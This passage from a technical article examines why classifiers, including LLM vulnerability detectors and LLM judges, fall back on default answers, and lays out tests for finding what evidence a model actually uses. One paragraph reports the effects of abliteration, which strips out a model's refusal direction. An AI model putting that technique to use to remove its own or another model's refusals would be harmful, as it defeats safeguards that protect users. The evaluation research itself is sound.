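Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked the six small models directly whether the code contained a security vulnerability. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, without letting the model write anything first. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions that each model flagged.

| Model | Direct yes/no question | Written verdict |
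|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 68.0% |

All six models leaned strongly towards "yes" when they had to answer at once. The four Qwen models flagged far fewer functions when they gave a written verdict, which they do only after reasoning at length. So the default answer depends on both the model and how it is asked, and testing one prompt does not establish what the model will do with another. The study used only one prompt for its written verdicts.

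Changes to a model's weights can also move its default without changing its evidence much. Some users of open models apply abliteration, which removes the internal direction that leads a model to refuse requests. In seven of eight models changed this way, the net score stayed within about 0.035 of the original's, but the default often moved. Qwen3-8B, for example, flagged both versions of 41% of the pairs before the change and 27% after it. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, went from flagging both versions of 55% of the pairs to 99%, and its net score fell from 0.13 to almost zero.

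Training for the task can have a similar effect. OpenVul-Qwen3-4B-GRPO, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to find vulnerabilities, flags 96% of all functions, while Qwen3-4B flags 40%. Its F1 is higher (0.67 against 0.50), but its net score is lower (0.03 against 0.10).

### Default answers in judge models

Researchers often use a second language model as a judge to read a long answer and report its conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave three open judge models the written analyses without the code, then compared the conclusions they reported with the verdict lines. For the median model, two judges matched 99.9% of the verdict lines and the third, gpt-oss-120b, matched 96.8%.

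When gpt-oss-120b disagreed, it almost always classified an analysis with the verdict "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". About two thirds of these cases involved repaired functions, so correct pairs became pairs with both versions flagged. With this judge, GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs fell from 11.1% to 6.4%. A judge that is almost always right can still distort a score if its few errors all favour one answer.

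Some outputs had no verdict line, often because the model had reached its length limit. The three judges still gave an answer for at least 99.7% of these outputs, and called 44% to 57% of them "vulnerable". Another judge, Grok 4.3, answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it received. This is literally correct, because the question was whether the analysis concluded that the function was vulnerable, and an empty analysis contains no conclusion. But the answer would count as a verdict on the code, although the model being tested never gave one.

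Sometimes the judge finds a real contradiction between a model's verdict line and its analysis. The abliterated version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" on the verdict line for both members of 99% of the pairs, but the judges agreed with only about two thirds of those lines. When the judges' readings replaced the verdict lines, the model's share of correct pairs rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. Its default was therefore much stronger in the verdict line than in the analysis that followed.

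### Much higher scores when the model sees both versions

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports pair scores that seem to contradict these results. GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% on 200 pairs from PrimeVul, while the seven models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study got between 7% and 18% of their PrimeVul pairs right.

The difference comes largely from the procedure. Gao and colleagues showed the model both versions at once and asked for two labels, so the model can find the changed lines and work out which version is the repair. If it knows that exactly one version is vulnerable, guessing gets half the pairs right and reverses the other half. Always labeling the shorter version vulnerable would have been right for 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, many of which also come from PrimeVul. A model could therefore score 90.8% without knowing much about security.

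The same study also tested the models on single functions, about half of them vulnerable. These results are much closer to those of Cichoń and Dmitruk.

| Model | Accuracy, single functions | Recall, single functions | Pairs correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 62.2% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 70.5% | 80.3% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
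| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 83.3% | 41.5% | 28.2% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 92.9% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 81.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.8% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 37.4% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B had almost the same accuracy on single functions, but Gemini caught 92.9% of the vulnerable ones and Qwen caught 13.1%. When they saw the two versions of a function together, Gemini still usually flagged both as vulnerable and Qwen still usually flagged neither, even though a comparison would have shown that the versions differed.

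GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed almost four times as many pairs as it got right. Something in the pairs must have steered it towards the wrong answer. It may have treated the added check as a sign of danger, or it may have tended to flag the function in a particular position. Showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations and would also help check the high scores.

GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the pairs right but only 59.8% of the single functions, so the paired task was clearly easier for it, although Gao and colleagues describe that task as the harder one. Comparing two versions is a legitimate task, for instance when reviewing a proposed repair, but it does not measure whether a model can find a flaw in code that nobody has repaired yet.

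### Systems that get more pairs right

Several systems from 2026 improved on earlier results while still judging one function at a time. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses code from outside the function, which may contain evidence that the function itself does not. One agent lists suspicious lines, and a second traces the variables in those lines through other files in the project. A third argues for and against the vulnerability using only the traced code, and a fourth checks the argument and can overrule the verdict.

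In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) keep a single detector but improve its harness, the program that prepares the model's instructions and reads its answer. An optimising agent repeatedly rewrites the harness based on which of 202 pairs the detector got wrong. They then test the finished harness on PrimeVul.

The table compares these systems on the 435 PrimeVul pairs. It includes ReVD, an earlier model trained for the task, and VulTrial, in which several agents act out a trial. The numbers of reversed pairs are derived from the published figures.

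| System | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 122 | 63 | 59 |
| MetaVul with GPT-4o, improved harness | 103 | 61 | 42 |
| VulTrial with GPT-4o | 81 | 50 | 31 |
| ReVD | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| MetaVul with GPT-4o, original harness | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| coin toss (expected) | 109 | 109 | 0 |

AEGIS has the most correct pairs, but ReVD has the larger difference between correct and reversed pairs. Fang and colleagues partly explain this by saying that ReVD flags many functions, which keeps reversed pairs rare and inflates the difference. This explanation fails because, under the null model, flagging more functions at random makes correct and reversed pairs rarer by the same amount, so it cannot raise the difference above zero. In any case, a gap of nine pairs is too small to show which system is better.

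The improved MetaVul harness labels both versions correctly in fewer pairs than coin flips would, but it is still clearly better than chance because it gets both versions wrong in far fewer pairs. Its default also changed from flagging code to clearing it. The number of pairs with both versions flagged fell from 178 to 83, and the number with both cleared rose from 127 to 188.

The same study reports larger improvements. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share of correct pairs on PrimeVul rose by 25.8 percentage points, to about 39%. For Opus 5, a harness developed with Opus 4.6 raised it by 14.7 points. The harnesses that did best on the development data all flagged 31% to 49% fewer functions there. Under the null model, lowering the flag rate from 90% to 60% raises the share of correct pairs from 9% to 24% without any new evidence. But no fixed flag rate gives more than 25%, so the 39% cannot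 come from a better flag rate alone.

Cichoń and Dmitruk mention one much higher result, 64% of the same 435 pairs. Wang and Huang (2026) achieved it with a multi-agent system that first writes down how the code is supposed to behave. This may help because the detector can then look for the check that ought to be there instead of for suspicious operations.

Another approach is to train on pairs of versions of the same function. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) does this with CodeBERT, a small pretrained network for code, and pairs from the Linux operating system. Besides the usual loss for wrong labels, it penalises the network for representing the two versions in nearly the same way. This penalty has twice the weight of the penalty for two unrelated functions with opposite labels.

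| Network | F1 | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.67 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CodeBERT | 0.66 | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| PatchCon | 0.61 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% |

PatchCon has the lowest F1 of the three and by far the most correct pairs. When Lu and colleagues left the repaired counterparts out of the training pairs, only 7.2% of the test pairs were correct. When they gave the counterparts the same weight as unrelated functions, 27.1% were correct.

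The changed lines also have to be in the network's input. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and in almost half of the test pairs at least one version was longer than that. PatchCon reads long functions in several pieces and combines the results. Without this step, its share of correct pairs fell to 15.5%. If a repair lies beyond the part that a network reads, the network may receive identical input for both versions.

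CodeBERT's default depends heavily on its training data. After training on the balanced Linux pairs, it caught 92.4% of the vulnerable functions but also raised false alarms on 88.9% of the repaired ones. Fang and colleagues list results for CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul's own data, where it caught 9.7% of the vulnerable functions and raised false alarms on 10.1% of the repaired ones. Only about 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable, which probably explains why CodeBERT defaulted to "not vulnerable" after training on them. Class sizes cannot explain why it defaulted to "vulnerable" after training on the Linux data, because the two classes there were equal in size.

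### Would moving the threshold help?

As with the image detectors, moving the threshold can help only if a model's scores already separate the classes. Suppose two models compute the following logits for "vulnerable" and flag a function when its logit is above zero.

| Model | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Both logits after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leans towards "vulnerable" | 3 | 1 | 1 and −1 |
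| ignores the repair | 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 |

This simple form of calibration corrects the first model but not the second, whose one-sided rule responds only to something both versions contain. Adding a constant to the scores cannot change which version of a pair scores higher, so a ranking test shows whether calibration can help.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's direct yes/no question is such a test for the six small models. The vulnerable version had the higher probability of "yes" in 45% to 55% of the pairs, which is about chance. These models' strong leaning towards "yes" is therefore not the main problem, and moving the threshold would mostly replace one default with the other. Qwen3-14B ranked only 45% of the pairs correctly when it answered at once, but its written verdicts ranked 57% correctly, so reasoning helped this model where calibration could not have.

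Lu and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion about UniXcoder. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds, was 0.54, while random scores would give about 0.50. Changing the threshold would therefore help little. For PatchCon, the area was 0.62.

GPT-5.2 may be different. Its recall of 93.0% and false-alarm rate of 83.8% correspond to a d′ of 0.49 and a criterion of −1.23, a strong lean towards "vulnerable". Claude Opus 4.8 has a d′ of 0.42 and a criterion of −0.34. Judged by d′, GPT-5.2 separates the classes at least as well as Opus, although its net score is much lower. If its scores for the two classes followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold midway between the curves' centres would raise its net score from 0.09 to about 0.19.

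The net score still depends partly on the flag rate. A model that flags 99% of all functions cannot have a net score above 0.02, however good its underlying evidence is. Some of the 37 models with a net score near zero may therefore have useful scores but an extreme threshold. An extreme threshold cannot explain the near-zero net scores of models that flag about half of all functions, such as Mistral-7B, which flags 53% and has a net score of 0.005.

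The calculation for GPT-5.2 uses a single threshold, so it cannot show whether calibration would help. The same was true of BERT in the test on pupils' answers. The published results for AEGIS and MetaVul cannot show this either, because they include verdicts but no scores. The two-version test by Gao and colleagues is also insufficient, since a model that can rank two functions side by side may still be unable to score each one on its own.

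Researchers could get a rough answer without access to a model's internal scores by asking it for a verdict on each function many times and using the share of "vulnerable" answers as that function's score. If the vulnerable version usually had the higher share, a stricter cut-off would correct some of the pairs in which the model now flags both versions. For example, a function could be flagged only when at least nine out of ten answers are "vulnerable".

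## Which tests reveal what a model counts as evidence?

Suppose the law firm wants to find out which rule its contract model has learned. The model labels every contract in the ordinary test split correctly, so more contracts from the same sources won't help. The firm has to change the evidence in the contracts and see how the model's score changes. It can do this in five steps, and only the fourth requires access to the model's internals.

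### Step 1: build the four cells

The firm first chooses two pieces of evidence to compare, here the termination clause and the word "perpetual". If nobody suspects a particular word, software can suggest candidates. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. They kept the patterns with a reliable statistical link to a label, then checked texts that contain a pattern but don't have the label it is linked to. A model that relies on the pattern makes more errors on these texts. The firm's data contains no such texts, so the firm has to write them.

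The firm takes 50 contracts and writes four versions of each: one with only the clause, one with only the word "perpetual", one with both and one with neither. Using the same contract for all four versions keeps length, subject and layout nearly constant. If the firm collected real contracts for each combination instead, those with neither feature might all be short, and the model might be reacting to their length.

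| The contract contains | Intended rule | One-sided: looks only for the heading "Termination" | Reversed: "yes" unless "perpetual" appears | Two-sided: weighs clause against "perpetual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clause under "Termination" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "perpetual" only | no | no | no | no |
| neither | no | no | yes | undecided |
| both | yes | yes | no | undecided |
| a clause under "Duration" | yes | no | yes | yes |

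The four cells don't distinguish the intended rule from the heading rule, so the firm needs the extra row.

Contracts with both features distinguish the reversed rule from a two-sided model that only leans towards "yes". The reversed rule answers "no" to these contracts, while a leaning model such as z = 1 + 4x₁ − 4x₂ answers "yes" to them, as it does to contracts with neither feature.

Suppose the firm gets these results:

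| Version | Correct answer | Labelled "yes" | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| clause only | yes | 50 of 50 | 4.0 |
| "perpetual" only | no | 0 of 50 | −4.5 |
| neither | no | 48 of 50 | 3.5 |
| both | yes | 1 of 50 | −4.0 |

The model gets only 103 of the 200 documents right. Its average logits fit the formula z = 3.5 + 0.5x₁ − 8x₂, which means it mostly follows the reversed rule and only weakly follows the intended one. Logits near zero for the contracts with neither feature would have counted against a default, and so would the same answer in the last two rows. With 50 documents per cell, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a pattern this strong but too large to detect a subtle one.

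The test can wrongly clear a model if the firm has picked the wrong sign. The template behind the "no" contracts has other features, such as its signature block. If the model relies on one of those instead, typing "perpetual" into other contracts won't change its answers. The firm should therefore also add a termination clause to complete template contracts and see whether the answer changes to "yes".

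### Step 2: try blank inputs

A quicker test is to give the model an input without any evidence, which takes only a few queries and no edited documents. Suppose an empty document gets a logit of 3.1 and a page of random English words gets 3.4, so the model answers "yes" to both with over 95% confidence. Neither input contains a termination clause, so these answers are also wrong.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used this test to measure answer bias in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They showed it one negative and one positive film review with their labels and then asked it to classify the text "N/A". It gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input. With two labels, this moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. They averaged the results for several blank inputs,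 and the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. *RBCorr* (2026) still compares newer corrections of yes/no bias with this method.

No change of threshold, including this correction, would fix the contract model, because it gives almost the same logit to contracts with only the clause as to contracts with neither feature.

The result also depends on which "blank" input the tester uses. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested the language model GPT-J on hate-speech detection. The model favored neither label when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the words came from the hate-speech dataset. Those words are not free of content, so the 95% may reflect what the model treats as evidence as much as its default answer.

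"N/A" isn't neutral either. With no examples in the prompt, calibrating GPT-J with inputs such as "N/A" lowered its average F1 on three collections of tweets from 56.0 to 30.9, while calibrating with random words from those collections raised it to 65.9. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that in tasks comparing two texts, a model given "N/A" for both may reasonably predict that one follows from the other, so the calibration measures a bias that the input itself created.

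Random words from the firm's own contracts would be misleading too. Suppose its contracts are all equally long and "perpetual" appears once in each "no" contract, or once in every two contracts overall. A random text of the same length would have a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of containing the word. The model would answer "no" to those texts and "yes" to the other 61%, both with great confidence. The average probability of "yes" would be about 59%, which looks like a slight lean towards "yes". The firm should therefore look at the individual scores as well as their average.

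Consistent answers to several kinds of blank input suggest a default but do not prove one. A blank page is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may treat it differently from a real contract that lacks both features. A model that only leans toward one class can also give the same answer each time. Scores near 50%, or answers that change between blank inputs, would count against a fixed default.

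### Step 3: change one piece of evidence at a time

The firm now edits individual contracts and records how far each edit moves the logit.

| Starting version | Edit | Correct answer | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | add a termination clause | no → yes | 3.5 → 4.0 | +0.5 |
| neither | add "perpetual" | stays no | 3.5 → −4.5 | −8.0 |
| "perpetual" only | replace the word with "indefinite" | stays no | −4.5 → 3.3 | +7.8 |
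| clause only | delete the clause | yes → no | 4.0 → 3.5 | −0.5 |
| clause only | reword an unrelated sentence | stays yes | 4.0 → 3.9 | −0.1 |

The clause should decide the answer but hardly changes the logit. Replacing "perpetual" with a near-synonym reverses the answer, so the model is responding to the word rather than its meaning. The last edit is a placebo, which shows how much the logit changes when nothing relevant does. If the clause had changed the logit a lot and "perpetual" had changed it no more than the placebo did, that would have been evidence against the reversed rule.

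Logits are better than probabilities for this comparison. Adding the clause raises the logit of "yes" by 0.5, which looks negligible as a change in probability from 97% to 98%. If the model had started at 50%, the same increase in the logit would have raised the probability to 62%.

Removing one piece at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. If "perpetual" is in both the title and the third paragraph, deleting only one occurrence may not change the logit. The firm should also delete all occurrences together.

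#### Where the method comes from

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80% accurate on other originals but only 51% on the revised versions. It had learned, for example, to associate "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones, and the workers had left such words alone because they don't express a verdict. Trained on both versions, the classifier reached 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions.

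In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such edits a standard form of test. A contrast set consists of a test item and one or more slightly changed versions, usually with a different correct answer. The model gets credit for a set only if it labels every version correctly, so a paired test is the smallest case. Experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, including these four:

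| Task | Original items | Edited items | Sets with every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdicts of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| what a phrase in a sentence refers to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited items were not simply harder, since the researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited versions. The last row looks much like a default, because the model usually kept the same answer whichever phrase ended the sentence. The final phrase modifies "demanded" in "they demanded talks with great urgency", but it modifies "talks" in "they demanded talks with local US commanders".

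For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand take about a working week. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. They also point out that contrast sets can only show that a model doesn't follow a rule, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

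#### Automatic edits and their checks

Language models now write many of the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used one language model to remove suspicious patterns from the sentence pairs and a second to check that the correct label hadn't changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, it hadn't changed in 94. Of ten patterns linked to a label in the training data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six. One pattern with a very strong link to a label affected neither network, so a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it.

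The same method found that BERT relied on none of the suspicious words in film reviews, but it could have missed such reliance. Many of those words expressed a verdict, and the edits had to preserve the verdict, so the edited review still had to contain other words that expressed it. A model that counts such words would hardly change its prediction.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) uses two networks to edit photographs automatically. One finds a part of the image, such as a wheel or a road, and the other changes its appearance, for instance to wood or snow. The researchers then measure how many predictions change.

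A model may react to the editor's style instead of the intended change, because edits can leave detectable traces. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, it succeeded 77.3% of the time. Placebo edits, which the same editor makes without the intended change, help to rule out this problem. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses this kind of control, comparing edits that damage a paper's argument with edits that leave it sound.

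*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a judge model with five automatic checks. For biographies, for example, the rewritten text must differ from the original, contain no leftover profession words or forbidden substitutes, and be between 0.75 and 1.3 times the original length. The firm could adapt these checks to confirm that "perpetual" is gone and that no similar word has replaced it.

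Editing the input is a more reliable test than asking a language model which change would reverse its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) compared such explanations with the models' answers to every possible input in small datasets and found the explanations unreliable.

### Step 4: look inside the model

If the firm has access to the model's weights, it can check their signs, as Rajan and Lee did with image detectors. Here the clause has a weight of 0.5, "perpetual" has −8, and the bias term is 3.5, so most of the score for "yes" comes from the bias term. A large positive weight on the clause and a negative bias term would have been evidence against a "yes" default. In a deep network the signs are less informative, because earlier layers can compute opposite features.

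Ablation tests the same thing. If the firm sets the "perpetual" feature to 0, the model predicts "yes" for every training contract. If it sets the clause feature to 0, no predictions change. But the result depends on the replacement value. Researchers often replace a feature with its average, which is 0.5 for "perpetual" in the firm's training data. The logits then become 0 for contracts with the clause and −0.5 for those without it, which makes the model look undecided and hides its strong default.

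#### Probes

A probe shows whether a model's activations contain information about the clause, but not whether the model uses it, as the probes of vulnerability detectors showed. The probe may also have learned the wrong feature, even if its AUC is perfect. Suppose T is 1 if the clause is present, N is 1 if the word "perpetual" is absent, and both are 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every contract with the clause above every contract without it, so both have a perfect AUC, but only the second changes when someone adds "perpetual".

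Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested probes trained to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service from the activations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the training data, opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, these edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Placebo edits moved scores very little.

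Most of this effect disappeared when the two opinions were uncorrelated in training. Choosing probes by their accuracy on reviews where the opinions disagreed also helped, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy. The firm should therefore train its probe on equal numbers of contracts from all four cells. No probe can separate the clause from the missing word using the original contracts alone, and causal scrubbing has the same limit.

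These results depend on the quality of the edits. Klein had two language models judge them, and both accepted 93% of the edits that changed a person's gender in a biography but only 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews. The judges often disagreed, so some of the rejected edits may have been fine.

#### What attribution maps leave out

An attribution map highlights the parts of an input that contributed to the answer. In the firm's model, a common method such as integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its value, if it starts from an input with no features. For a contract with neither feature, the map is blank, although the model answers "yes" with 97% confidence. For a contract with only the clause, the map highlights the clause, which will stand out if the software rescales the colours to make the largest contribution brightest. A lawyer would probably conclude that the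 model answered "yes" because it found the clause, although the clause contributed only 0.5 of the model's score of 4.0.

To test this weakness, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. For images without one, standard attribution maps highlighted pixels of other colours, which raised the score for "no green pixel". The maps did not show that a green pixel would have lowered that score.

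Their remedy is to compute the map for an answer on inputs that belong to the other class. On an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green pixel" gave that pixel a negative value. The firm could likewise map the score for "yes" on a contract that contains "perpetual", where the word would have a contribution of −8.

Hesse and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions to test whether the hidden half of the rule matters. In training, every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. They trained one model normally, penalised a second whenever its map for "benign" highlighted the patch, and penalised a third whenever its map for either answer did. The table gives the share of images each model labelled correctly.

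| Image | In the training data? | Ordinary training | Penalty for "benign" maps | Penalty for both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign with patch | present | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| malignant without patch | present | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| benign without patch | absent | 4% | 66% | 74% |
| malignant with patch | absent | 0% | 17% | 43% |

The first model learned a reversed rule, "malignant unless there is a patch". The second seems much better on images without patches, but it still labels most malignant lesions with a patch as benign. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this model no longer uses the patch as evidence for "benign" but still uses its absence as evidence for "malignant".

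They describe the third model as largely free of the bias because it averages 81% accuracy on images without patches, the same as a model trained without any. But adding a patch still cuts its accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last row), which suggests otherwise. Some of that drop may come from the patch being an unfamiliar object. The study doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't report how the model trained without patches handled images with them.

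*On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) found by statistical analysis that the absence of features matters in ordinary image networks too. Hesse and colleagues later took photographs that a network had classified correctly and pasted in image fragments that suppressed an important feature. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random fragments. Most of this effect came from the fragments' own content, which often resembled other classes. When the fragments could only suppress features, they changed 8.2% of the predictions, compared with 3.5% for random fragments.

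#### Pertinent negatives

Another type of explanation identifies what is missing from the input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu, so chills and sputum are pertinent negatives. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a small addition to the input that would change the label.

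The method searches for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · r(x + δ)

The term f is low when the model prefers another label. The next two terms keep the addition small, and r, which is calculated with an autoencoder, penalizes unrealistic results. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would have turned it into a 5.

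For a contract with neither feature, the search would find "perpetual". The explanation, "yes, because the word 'perpetual' is missing", would correctly describe the reversed rule. Under the intended rule, no addition could turn a "yes" into a "no", so a search that found nothing would count against the reversed rule.

However, a two-sided model that leans towards "yes" would give the same explanation for this contract. A pertinent negative shows that a feature counts against the answer, but it doesn't show whether the feature's absence is enough for that answer when other evidence points the opposite way. The firm still needs the contracts with both features to find that out.

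*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual edit. Searching for pertinent negatives therefore automates the third step and has the same weaknesses. It also requires a clear definition of what counts as "nothing" in the input. In images of handwritten digits, a black pixel means that there is no ink, but Hesse and colleagues point out that black areas in a natural photograph can carry meaning.

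### Step 5: repeat the training

The firm has so far tested one model. Suppose it trains five on the same contracts, with different random starting weights, and all five score 100% on the ordinary test split. Contracts with neither feature get average logits of 3.5, 2.9, 3.8, 3.1 and −0.4. Four of the models default to "yes", while the fifth leans only slightly towards "no". The 270 bracket classifiers differed even more, although they were equally accurate on familiar data.

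Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each and found the same nine patterns for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa every time. Scores on difficult examples were less stable. With one correction method, the standard deviation of BERT's accuracy across the three runs was 0.15 percentage points on ordinary sentence pairs and 2.87 points on HANS, a test in which shared words are a misleading clue.

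A few identical results are weak evidence about the next run. If all n runs follow the same rule, the share of runs that would follow another rule could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 45% for five runs and 14% for twenty. Repeated training is worthwhile if the firm wants to know whether its data or its method causes the fault. If it only wants to use one model, it has to test that model, because results for the others may not apply.

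If the firm uses a language model that it doesn't train itself, it should vary the prompt instead. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the same four labelled reviews in different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

### Matching the tests to the faults

Repetition shows whether a fault recurs, but one of the other tests has to find it first. The table lists what each of those other tests can detect if the tester chooses the right features to examine.

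| Test | Leaning threshold | One-sided rule that is too narrow | Reversed rule | False sign in a two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four cells | yes | only with unusual wordings added | yes | yes |
| blank inputs | a hint | no | a hint | no |
| single edits | yes, from the logits | only for the wordings tried | yes | yes |
| weight signs and ablation | partly | no | yes, if the replacement value is suitable | yes |
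| probes | no | only whether unused evidence exists | only whether unused evidence exists | no |
| attribution map for the model's own answer | no | sometimes | no | sometimes |
| attribution map on inputs from the other class | no | no | yes, but looks like a false sign | yes |
| pertinent negatives | no | no | yes, but looks like a false sign | yes |
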